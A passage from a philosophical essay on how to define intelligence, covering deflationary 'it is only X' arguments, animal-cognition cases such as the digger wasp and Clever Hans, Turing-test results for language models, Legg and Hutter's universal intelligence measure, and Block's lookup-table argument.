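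The survey did not compare people's opinions before and after they learned how a system works, so it cannot show how much of the scepticism comes from the AI effect. The respondents were mostly academics in Europe and North America, and they judged models that are now about two years old. Their criteria of generalisation and adaptability are more informative than their verdicts, because a system can handle new situations whether or not anyone understands how it works.

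### "It is only X"

People often defend a sceptical verdict with a short argument: the system is only doing X, so it is not intelligent. For Deep Blue, X is search. For an animal that has learned a trick it may be association, and for a language model it is next-word prediction. The argument needs a premise that usually goes unstated:

1. The system produces its behaviour by doing X.
2. Nothing that produces its behaviour by doing X is intelligent.
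3. So the system is not intelligent.

If the only support for premise 2 is that X is a mechanism we can describe without the word "intelligent", the premise also excludes people, because neuroscientists can describe brains that way too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, calls this mistake the Redescription Fallacy, which is inferring that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because we can also explain its operations in less abstract, more deflating terms.

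*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) similarly argues that a thermostat's response to temperature is no less real because it comes from "just" a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. But nobody concludes that the thermostat is intelligent. Exposing the fallacy removes a bad argument against a machine's intelligence, but it gives no reason to think the machine is intelligent.

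Premise 2 is not much more plausible when X is more specific than a physical mechanism. Chess players also search, though through far fewer positions than Deep Blue, and much human learning is associative. Prediction is also a core principle of human language processing, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), which adds that the leading models have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word.

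A critic can answer that people do more than predict words. That is true, but the argument then depends on what the machine lacks. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that the tokens a model handles have no real-world referents, meaning or experience behind them, so confusing a model of the mind with a mind is a category mistake. This is a better argument than "it is only prediction" because it specifies what is supposed to be missing. The critic must still show that the models lack these things and that intelligence, as opposed to linguistic meaning or experience, requires them.

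*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a deflating explanation must meet before it can make a mental explanation superfluous. One is that the two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. An explanation of someone's behaviour in terms of nerve cells does not obviously compete with one in terms of her beliefs. Kim's exclusion argument could be used to argue that it does, but that would threaten human beliefs as much as a machine's. A critic who thinks the explanations compete only in machines has to explain why.

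Second, the deflating explanation must be better. It is often simpler because it leaves out beliefs and reasoning. But "it predicts the next token" fits whatever a model writes, so it gives no reason to expect one answer rather than another. Physicists could likewise attribute everything people do to matter in motion without being able to predict what anyone will do next.

The phrase "next-token prediction" explains little because it names a task rather than a method. A model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ..." is predicting a word, and it might do so by recalling a familiar sentence or by applying a rule of inference. Grzankowski (2024) observes in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that users would not be satisfied with just any next token. We still need to explain how the model arrives at a good one. The term "search" is more informative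 because it describes a procedure, from which we can work out where Deep Blue would be strong or weak.

### Morgan's canon and the digger wasp

Students of animal behaviour have a rule, stated by the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan in 1894, that nobody should interpret an action as the outcome of a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan had watched his dog learn to open a garden gate by pushing its head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch. A passer-by who saw only the learned behaviour might have thought that the dog understood latches.

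On an associative explanation, the dog has linked pushing at that place with getting out. On a cognitive explanation, he represents how the latch holds the gate shut and works out what to do. If he understands latches, he should quickly manage a similar one in a new position, which the associative explanation gives us less reason to expect. Both explanations are hypotheses about physical processes in a brain, so evidence for the associative one helps show which mechanism the dog has, not whether a physical mechanism is involved.

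Morgan's canon guards against overestimating animals after a single impressive performance. But it doesn't show that the lower explanation is true, and the lower explanation isn't always simpler, since an animal might need hundreds of separate associations to do what one general rule would do. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't rule out higher processes where there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

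The digger wasp *Sphex* became the best-known illustration of how behaviour that looks intelligent can stop looking so on closer study. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. This happens forty times, and she never pulls the cricket straight in. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and Daniel Dennett used the story for decades.

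Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the experiment back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879, and found that the results had been mixed from the beginning:

| Investigator | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Colonies of one *Sphex* species | Wasps in some colonies repeated the visit every time, one of them forty times; in another colony, wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in |
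| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | She broke the routine after a few trials on each day they described |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei*, a related digger wasp | Up to twenty repeats before the wasp dragged her prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* wasps | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons |

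Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Repeating the visit to the burrow can also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, and Jane Brockmann thought that checking again was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

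Digger wasps are much more flexible in other parts of their lives. Gerard Baerends found that an *Ammophila* wasp looks after several nests at once, and that a single inspection of a nest affects how much food she brings to it for the rest of that day and the next. The University of Cambridge reports that wasps in a 2025 study on a Surrey heath remembered the locations of up to nine nests and fed their offspring in order of age. According to the University of Exeter, mothers waited longer before bringing more food when the experimenters swapped in larger caterpillars, though they made mistakes, especially when they had more young to feed.

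These findings show that getting stuck in one routine was poor evidence about wasps' abilities in general. They do not prove that wasps reason, since associative learning might account for some of the findings. Keijzer suggests the story appeals to people partly because they automatically sort things around them into agents and non-agents, and the wasp seems to switch from one to the other as they read. If so, the story's popularity is evidence for Turing's remark about our state of mind.

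### When a deflating explanation works

Wooldridge's facts were incomplete, but his method was reasonable. He described a change in conditions that a thoughtful animal should cope with and a fixed routine should not. The same method worked for Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans nearly always failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he was responding to small movements that questioners made without realising it. "He is only reading cues" was a good objection to the claim that Hans could calculate, because it correctly predicted when he would fail. It also implied that he had a different and rather impressive ability.

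Claims about language models can meet the same standard. Unlike "it is only predicting tokens", the claim "it is only matching familiar wording" predicts failures. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even to a version in which the mother had died in the crash. In those cases they were evidently answering the familiar riddle instead of the one they had been given.

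How much such a failure counts against a more general ability depends on its cause. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" largely because they receive text as tokens rather than separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make mistakes like the one about the surgeon. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that they cannot reason, because they get so many other questions right. If a model solved only problems whose wording it had seen before, and failed whenever the details changed, there would be good reason to say that it was only matching words.

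## Defining intelligence by performance, and whether that separates it from other skills

Pfungst found out what Clever Hans could do by changing the conditions and watching the results. The performance view defines intelligence entirely by such results, which fits the argument from shared mechanism. But every ability, including digestion, has characteristic outputs, so a useful definition has to say which outputs matter, and do more than list the ones people admire.

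### Turing's test

In 1950, Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that can be tested by experiment. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which witness is the person. Typing hides the witnesses' voices and appearance. The interrogator can raise any topic, which makes the game about as broad as Descartes's language test.

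In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe Turing as reasoning that if people cannot tell a human from a machine, they have no grounds for calling the human intelligent and the machine not. Turing did not set a pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a computer from a human after five minutes. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, which requires that interrogators do no better than chance.

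The Turing test takes human conversation as its standard. An octopus would fail it, and so might a brilliant Martian who could not converse like a human. Turing accepted that an intelligent machine could fail, so these cases are not an objection to the test as he meant it. But the test leaves open what the octopus, the Martian and a machine that passed would have in common if all three were intelligent.

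### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that did not mention human beings. After surveying about seventy earlier definitions, they settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

In their framework an agent is anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far. The environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that registers how well things are going. A maze might give a reward for reaching the exit, and a chess game for winning. An agent's score is then:

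Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history.
- μ is one environment. *E* contains every environment that a computer program could generate, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed limit, here 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
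- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and each correct guess earns 0.01. In one version, both coins always land heads, and the shortest program for it is 3 bits long. In the other, the coins are fair, and the shortest program is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The two versions have weights of 1/8 = 0.125 and 1/32 = 0.03125, respectively.

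| Agent | Reward with loaded coins | Reward with fair coins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0156 |
| Always guesses two heads | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.1328 |
| Starts with one head, changes its guess after repeated losses | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.1375 |

The third agent loses two rounds before it adjusts to the loaded coins, and with fair coins it sometimes abandons the best guess after a run of bad luck. It scores barely better than the agent that always guesses two. But if we add a third version, as simple as the first, in which both coins always land tails, the agent that adjusts gains another 0.1225, which nearly doubles its score, while the agent that always guesses two gains nothing. A fixed habit does well only in environments that happen to suit it, so agents that learn tend to score better across a wide range of environments.

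There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score therefore depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The choice of reference computer matters even more. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice can make an agent's score depend almost wholly on any single environment. If a simulated meal were the shortest program on the chosen computer, the measure would rank agents mainly by how well they controlled stomach acid. Legg and Hutter suggest restricting the choice, for example to the simplest possible computer, which would prevent this, but the restriction itself needs to be justified.

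Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. The formula is best read as a precise statement of an idea rather than a test anyone could run.

Universal intelligence has no boundary between intelligent and unintelligent things. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a scale from simple adaptive agents up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. A thermostat would score a little above the bottom, and so would a stomach if we counted its secretions as actions. Temperature has no boundary between hot and cold things either, yet it is a real quantity because laws connect it with pressure and many other quantities. Universal intelligence has no comparable laws so far, and *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that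 anyone will prove interesting structural properties of it.

### Coelho Mollo's four marks

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, does draw a boundary, though a vague one. He wants a notion of intelligence that favours no species, origin or mechanism in advance, that follows scientific usage, and that does some explanatory work which other notions do not already do. On his account, a system is intelligent if it often enough behaves in ways that are:

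- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or changing appropriately when circumstances are new, different or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or changing appropriately in the light of earlier experience.

A driver who brakes when she sees ice is flexible. If she skids on a bend one day and slows down before it the next, she is also adaptive. The words "often enough" exclude lucky successes, and the generality requirement excludes a system that can only recognise objects in pictures, however well it does so.

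Coelho Mollo calls these marks symptoms and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient for intelligence. He can therefore accept that they might misclassify a contrived case, such as a gigantic lookup table, so long as they work for systems that exist or realistically could. Because of how he understands cognition, he rejects a more liberal view on which nearly every system has at least a little intelligence.

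He takes cognition to be the processes that guide behaviour, including perception, memory, habits and built-in biases. Much of it is inflexible. For example, someone who measures the two lines in a visual illusion and finds them equal will still see one as longer. Bacteria and plants may also have cognition, depending on which processes count. He argues that if every cognitive system were slightly intelligent, calling one intelligent would tell us almost nothing beyond the fact that it is cognitive.

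Rationality adds a standard of correctness, such as sound reasoning or the best available choice, and a system can meet that standard in one small area. Deep Blue chose winning moves in chess, and AlphaGo did so in the board game Go. Coelho Mollo counts both as rational within their games but not as intelligent, because they could do nothing else. An animal that copes well with many situations might be intelligent even if it often fails to make the best choice.

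These comparisons show that "intelligent" need not be a synonym for either of the other words. They do not show that intelligence is a real kind, and Coelho Mollo says his account is neutral on that question. He also thinks it very plausible that quite different mechanisms produce intelligent behaviour. His four marks could therefore pick out a category like life, where living things share much more than the marks used to identify them, or one like jade, which is two different minerals.

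### Agents together with their surroundings

The discussion so far treats intelligence as something an individual has. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare three imaginary men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto takes many wrong turns on his way to a museum in Manhattan, but eventually gets there because the regular street grid limits where he can go. Notto carries a notebook of directions and arrives much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone on a walk in the woods and, with no notes or streets to guide him, cannot find his car.

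Barack and Jaegle test whether someone has a disposition by asking whether they would exhibit it when the occasion arose. Wotto would not navigate alone, so a man with his condition does not have the ability to navigate by himself. They conclude that the ability belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan, or to Notto with his notebook.

Otto also needs oxygen, but it seems absurd to count the air as part of whatever is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle reply that every kind of task requires oxygen, whereas the notebook helps with this kind in particular. They include only the more specific supports, and admit that this rule will not settle every case. If they are right, intelligence is always relative to some tasks and some context, and it makes no sense to compare a crow with a computer on a single scale, as Legg and Hutter's formula does.

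Their examples are a good warning against crediting a person or animal with what its tools contribute. But a tennis player without a racket still has a general ability to serve, and one could say the same of Notto when he leaves his notebook at home, because he can still navigate *with* a notebook, which not everyone can. Dependence on context also doesn't distinguish intelligence from other abilities. Cows can live on grass because microbes in their stomachs break down the tough plant fibre. By Barack and Jaegle's reasoning, the ability to digest grass belongs to the cow and its microbes together.

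### Doing something intelligently

People call single acts intelligent, as well as whole systems. A clown who trips on purpose may move exactly like a clumsy man who trips by accident, but only the clown's fall is clever. One tempting explanation is that hidden planning comes before the clown's fall but not the clumsy man's.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected the view that an act is intelligent only when intelligent planning comes before it. Planning is itself something that people do well or badly, so intelligent planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end. At least some acts must therefore be intelligent without prior planning. Ryle wrote that what separates sensible from silly operations is "not their parentage but their procedure". On this account, a clown's fall is intelligent because he attends to what he is doing and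 would adjust if the floor were wet or another clown got in the way.

Ryle made the same point about a soldier who hits a bull's-eye. If the soldier hit it by skill rather than luck, he can hit it again, or come close, when the wind strengthens or the target moves. A skilled man and a lucky one therefore differ in what they would do in other conditions, which is part of their output in the broad sense. Ryle's argument removes the need for a separate episode of planning behind each act, but a mechanism in the clown's brain must still control the fall and keep track of the floor.

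Ryle concluded that boxers, surgeons, poets and salesmen can all do their work intelligently. In *Intelligence Socialism*, Carlotta Pavese builds on this to argue against what she calls elitism, the view that intellectual skills have a special connection with intelligence. She finds elitism in IQ tests, which don't test manual dexterity, and in everyday inferences. People readily conclude that a mathematical genius is a genius, but are much less willing to conclude the same of a football genius.

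By "skill" Pavese means an area of learned expertise. Mathematics is theoretical, because it aims at truth. Chess aims at winning, so it is practical, but it is also intellectual, because people can play it in their heads. Carpentry is practical and embodied, since no one can do it without using muscles. Her moderate thesis is that skilled behaviour of all these kinds is intelligent:

1. Behaviour that is goal-directed, flexible and adaptive is intelligent.
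2. Skilled behaviour of every kind is goal-directed, flexible and adaptive.
3. So skilled behaviour of every kind is intelligent.

Much of Pavese's evidence for premise 2 comes from research on experts. Competition climbers have to work out how to climb unfamiliar walls after only a short inspection. Across several cultures, more skilled potters were also more likely to succeed with new shapes and techniques. In a study from the 1950s, workers who had rolled more than ten million cigars over seven years were still getting faster. Pavese accepts that this is a narrow sort of improvement, but other studies find that the quality of experts' performance also improves if they practise to correct their mistakes. By contrast, a zebra finch's song in the wild never changes, however beautiful it is.

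Pavese's strong thesis is that there is no principled difference in intelligence between intellectual and embodied skills. She accepts that some skills demand more than others, as graduate mathematics demands more than a first-year course, and that one craft may in practice encourage less innovation than another. But she denies that carpentry is less intelligent *because* it is carpentry.

Her main argument is that similar effects have similar causes, so if chess and carpentry are both goal-directed, flexible and adaptive, similar mental processes probably produce them. She adds that both kinds of skill, like thinking, build an unlimited range of products from a limited set of parts. A dancer combines positions into phrases and those into longer sequences, much as a speaker combines words into sentences. Conscious reasoning can also transform a physical skill. The high jumper Dick Fosbury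 had trouble clearing even the qualifying height for high-school competitions. Over about five years he worked out how to go over the bar backwards, and he won at the 1968 Olympics.

The principle about causes is the weakest part of the argument. Block's two sleeping drugs have a similar effect but work in different ways. His Disney Principle gives Pavese some support, because a demanding effect leaves fewer possible causes, but it gives no reason to think that only one is left. The comparison with sentences is suggestive but not conclusive, since an engineer could describe a coffee machine's fixed routine as steps within steps, and the machine would not be thinking. The moderate thesis is better supported, and it is enough to take away the special status of chess if one accepts the definition in premise 1.

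### An aptitude for theorising

Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, rejects that kind of definition, at least for the ordinary word. He argues that it makes sense to ask what a competent person is competent at, but not what an intelligent person is intelligent at. A child may show great intelligence in her first attempts at calculus, long before she is competent. An adult may become competent only after years of laborious instruction, which hardly suggests high intelligence. And if intelligence were competence, everyone who had never learned chess would be a stupid chess player.

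Hand proposes that intelligence is an aptitude for theorising. An aptitude is how easily someone acquires a competence, so a single test cannot reveal it, and teachers who watch pupils learn over months can judge it better. Theorising means producing, assessing and applying theories, in a broad sense that includes plans, arguments, stories and proofs. Nearly every activity involves theorising, but history and chess depend on it much more than some sports do.

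Pavese replies that if the same kinds of mental process produce every skill, it is arbitrary to reserve the word "intelligence" for some skills. This reply relies on her strong thesis. Hand is probably right about ordinary usage, and Pavese's own example of the two geniuses supports him. But we can't tell from usage whether a category is real, as the history of the word "jade" shows.

Hand's emphasis on the ease of learning is more useful, because a list of competences leaves it out. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence. Hand also makes the empirical claim that some people learn easily in all theory-heavy subjects. His only support is what everyone notices at school, although psychologists have far better evidence in the correlations among mental test scores.

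### Whether digestion and reflexes fail the test

Pavese says that digesting and sweating are not skills because they do not manifest in actions. This decides the question by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's narrow use of "ability" would. Testing whether digestion meets the behavioural marks is more informative.

Digestion fails a performance definition of intelligence less clearly than one might expect. The stomach releases more acid when protein arrives, and it empties a fatty meal more slowly than a lean one. In rats, the pancreas changes its mixture of enzymes over several days to match a new diet. These responses serve a purpose, vary with circumstances and depend on what has happened before. But they are few and narrow in range, and the stomach has no alternative method for dealing with something it can't digest, such as a pebble.

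Learning alone does not distinguish intelligence from reflexes, because some reflexes can be retrained. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick whether or not kicking is useful, but the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when her head turns can change. New glasses alter how far her eyes need to move, and the reflex adjusts over the following days until what she sees no longer seems to move when she turns her head.

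The immune system is the hardest case. It can make antibodies against synthetic chemicals that no animal ever met in nature. It produces a huge variety of cells and multiplies those that happen to bind the chemical, and it responds faster the next time. This behaviour is flexible and adaptive by any ordinary standard, and it plainly serves a purpose. Yet few people would put the immune system in the same class as someone who repairs an unfamiliar machine.

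Of Coelho Mollo's marks of intelligence, only generality gives a good reason not to count the immune system as intelligent. The immune system deals with countless different intruders, but its task is always of the same kind, whereas a person who can repair a machine can usually also find her way home and explain what was wrong with the machine. One could also deny that the immune system has goals of its own, but that requires an account of what having a goal involves.

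Relying on generality creates a difficulty for Pavese, who treats it as a kind of flexibility rather than a separate mark of intelligence. If coping with varied problems within one field is enough, carpentry qualifies, but the immune system seems to qualify too. If a system must cope with several fields, the immune system does not qualify, but neither does skill at carpentry or chess taken by itself. The carpenter still qualifies because of everything else she can do. On this stricter reading, intelligence belongs to whole systems rather than single skills, and it comes in degrees because there is no sharp rule for counting fields.

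### How machines do on these definitions

Jones and Bergen ran the imitation game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, then chose the one that seemed human. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some versions of the models received only basic instructions and background information, while others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

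| Machine | Chosen as human by undergraduates | By online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Machines have passed Turing's test by the usual standard. When GPT-4.5 played a character, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Even with only basic instructions, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did better overall than the 30% implied by Turing's prediction. In a later experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators judged the newer GPT-5 to be human in 59% of games and ELIZA in 17%.

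The effect of the character is a reason to doubt that the test mainly measures intelligence. The character doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model better at mathematics or reasoning. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Some people judged ELIZA human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone could not produce a pass, because a model must seem more human than about half of the real people it competes against. ELIZA's low scores support this argument. The models probably needed considerable competence to hold the conversation, but they also needed the right manner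 to be judged human.

Barack and Jaegle's account fits this result rather well. The system that passed was GPT-4.5 together with its instructions, and with poorer instructions the model did not reliably pass.

More recent results are better evidence of breadth. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the system could not simply have repeated the accepted answer.

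Machines are also acquiring embodied skills, which Pavese described as an unsolved problem for programmers. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind (November 2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Astra's result is more relevant to generality, because people also use that model for writing and science, while a high success rate at one factory job is compatible with a narrow skill.

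A language model that can converse, program, do mathematics and control a robot, even imperfectly, is much more general than Deep Blue was. It also meets Coelho Mollo's requirement of flexibility across many fields. It is less clear whether such a model is adaptive. If its parameters stay fixed during use, it can still adjust to earlier events in a conversation or task, but it loses what it learned afterwards unless something stores it. Whether the model has goals, or only behaves as if it did, depends on how one attributes goals. On Coelho Mollo's account, the strongest current systems are at least good candidates for intelligence, and the remaining doubts concern adaptivity and goals more than range.

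Legg and Hutter's measure gives no exact figure for any of these machines, though succeeding in more kinds of environment generally raises the score. Pavese's moderate thesis covers both the robot's work and the proof, to the extent that each is flexible and learned. Hand's definition gives a mixed result. He counts proofs as theories, so the machine that produced one was theorising. But he defines intelligence by how easily someone learns, and language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A model that picks up a new theoretical task from a few examples learns it easily if we ignore the training that made this possible. A child who picks up calculus quickly also relies on years of earlier learning, so it is not obvious that the training should count against the machine.

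## The lookup table that answers like a person

If intelligence is defined by performance, a system with the right outputs is intelligent whatever goes on inside it. In 1981 Block tried to refute all such definitions with an imaginary machine that could converse as well as a person for an hour. It would take its replies from a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output. Block thought that anyone who knew how the machine worked would see that it was not thinking. If he is right, two wholly physical systems can answer every question equally well although only one of them is intelligent. Premise 3 of the argument from shared mechanism would then be false, because it says that only outputs could distinguish intelligent abilities from others.

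### Improving the definition

Block begins by making the definition as hard to attack as he can. In its crudest form, it says that a system is intelligent if and only if it passes Turing's test. This makes the test infallible, which rules out the possibility that a machine passed by luck or that a clever person failed because the keyboard jammed.

Intelligence might instead be the *disposition* to pass. This solves the problem of luck, but a human judge still decides what counts as passing. Judges may reject a machine because it thinks in an unfamiliar way, or accept one that doesn't think. The chatbot ELIZA was convincing enough that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and requires "sensible" replies. He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, but he lets his opponents assume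 that they can.

Philosophers already had standard objections to behaviourism, the theory that mental states are dispositions to behave. Someone in pain may be determined to hide it, and an actor may writhe without feeling anything. The first sort of case also affects intelligence, since a clever person can play dumb, so Block replaces the disposition with a capacity, which she keeps. The second sort seems not to apply. It is easy to imagine someone faking pain, but how could something stupid pretend to be clever so well that it never slipped up, whatever anyone said to it? The final version of the definition is therefore much harder to refute:

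*Intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.*

### A machine that stores every conversation

English has a finite number of words, and nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite too. Block imagines a large and clever team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

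1. The interrogator types a sentence, *A*.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with *A*, picks one at random and types its second sentence, *B*.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, *C*.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with *A*, *B*, *C*, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Suppose the interrogator asks what Aunt Bertha had for breakfast and the machine types "kippers". If he asks again twenty minutes later, the machine will not contradict itself, even though it never works out what follows from its earlier answer, because its list contains only sensible conversations, and she doesn't forget the kippers for no reason in any of them.

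The machine meets the definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the definition is false and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

A lookup table could also control a body instead of typing replies. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of grainy black-and-white pictures, like newspaper photographs. Only finitely many such series are possible in an hour, and nobody would call the Martians stupid because their eyes worked this way. In principle, programmers could therefore list a suitable movement for every possible history of sensations and put the list in a robot. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version in which a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain, and the body goes on behaving exactly as before. The computer looks up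 the pattern of signals from the senses in one column, sends the muscles the signals in the next column, and opens the sheet named in the third.

### Echoes and Martians

Block argues that the table machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, but that this isn't true of every computer. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own although their parents did a great deal to produce it. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

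Block compares this with a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against the first and white against the second, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. He found the trick in a comic book. His games only echo his opponents' intelligence and are no evidence of his own, so they mislead anyone who judges him by his moves.

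Jones is easier to expose than the table machine, because he would not know what to do if he had to play one grandmaster alone. As with Clever Hans, a change of conditions would show what he could really do. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies only while someone at the other end can hear the questions. The table machine's programmers finish their work before the interrogator arrives, so the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply on its own and is therefore a problem for the definition.

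Block considers the machine unintelligent because it only matches and copies, which is too simple a process to count as intelligence. He points out that an identical table might come into existence by a cosmic accident. That table would echo nobody, but it would be just as stupid, because it would work the same way. The echo explains why such a simple process can look so impressive.

This is also why his argument does not require intelligent beings to share one mechanism. An engineer who wants a machine to draw conclusions from English sentences could write rules that work on English directly, or have the machine translate the sentences into logical notation and apply simpler rules to that. Human and Martian minds might differ as if their designers had made many such choices differently. The argument allows both to be intelligent, because neither merely looks up its replies.

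### The size objection

The table would be absurdly large. Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller machine would store a branching tree with a single reply to each remark. Because the interrogator types half the sentences, the tree would need about 10^750 branches, which is still far too many to build.

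Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents are saying what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. For example, it would be wrong to define a forgery as a painting that experts can expose, even if experts had exposed every forgery ever made, because there could be one they would miss.

He adds that the machine may be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, the whole table might fit in a space the size of a human head. If physics does rule the machine out, the reason concerns how much information fits into a given space, which has nothing to do with the psychology of thinking. He also suggests ways to make the table smaller. The conversation could be in Basic English, which has only 850 words, or the machine could use a few of ELIZA's tricks to imitate someone who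 gets bored and rambles.

These ways of shrinking the table are the least convincing part of his reply. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer messages than Block does and calculates that the number of entries in the table would be more than 17,000 digits long. Storing the interrogator's name separately, for example, would hardly reduce that number. A program that saved enough space by keeping track of grammar, facts and the topic of conversation would be doing what researchers try to make intelligent programs do.

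Another objection is that a table lasts only for a fixed time, while a person could carry on. Block answers that people die, so nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The critic may reply that people *would* carry on if they had unlimited memory and never got tired. Block accepts that this is probably true of people and not of the table. But to say so, the critic has to distinguish a person's way of understanding language from her memory and moods, and a definition based only on outputs doesn't allow that distinction.

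### Adding twenty numbers

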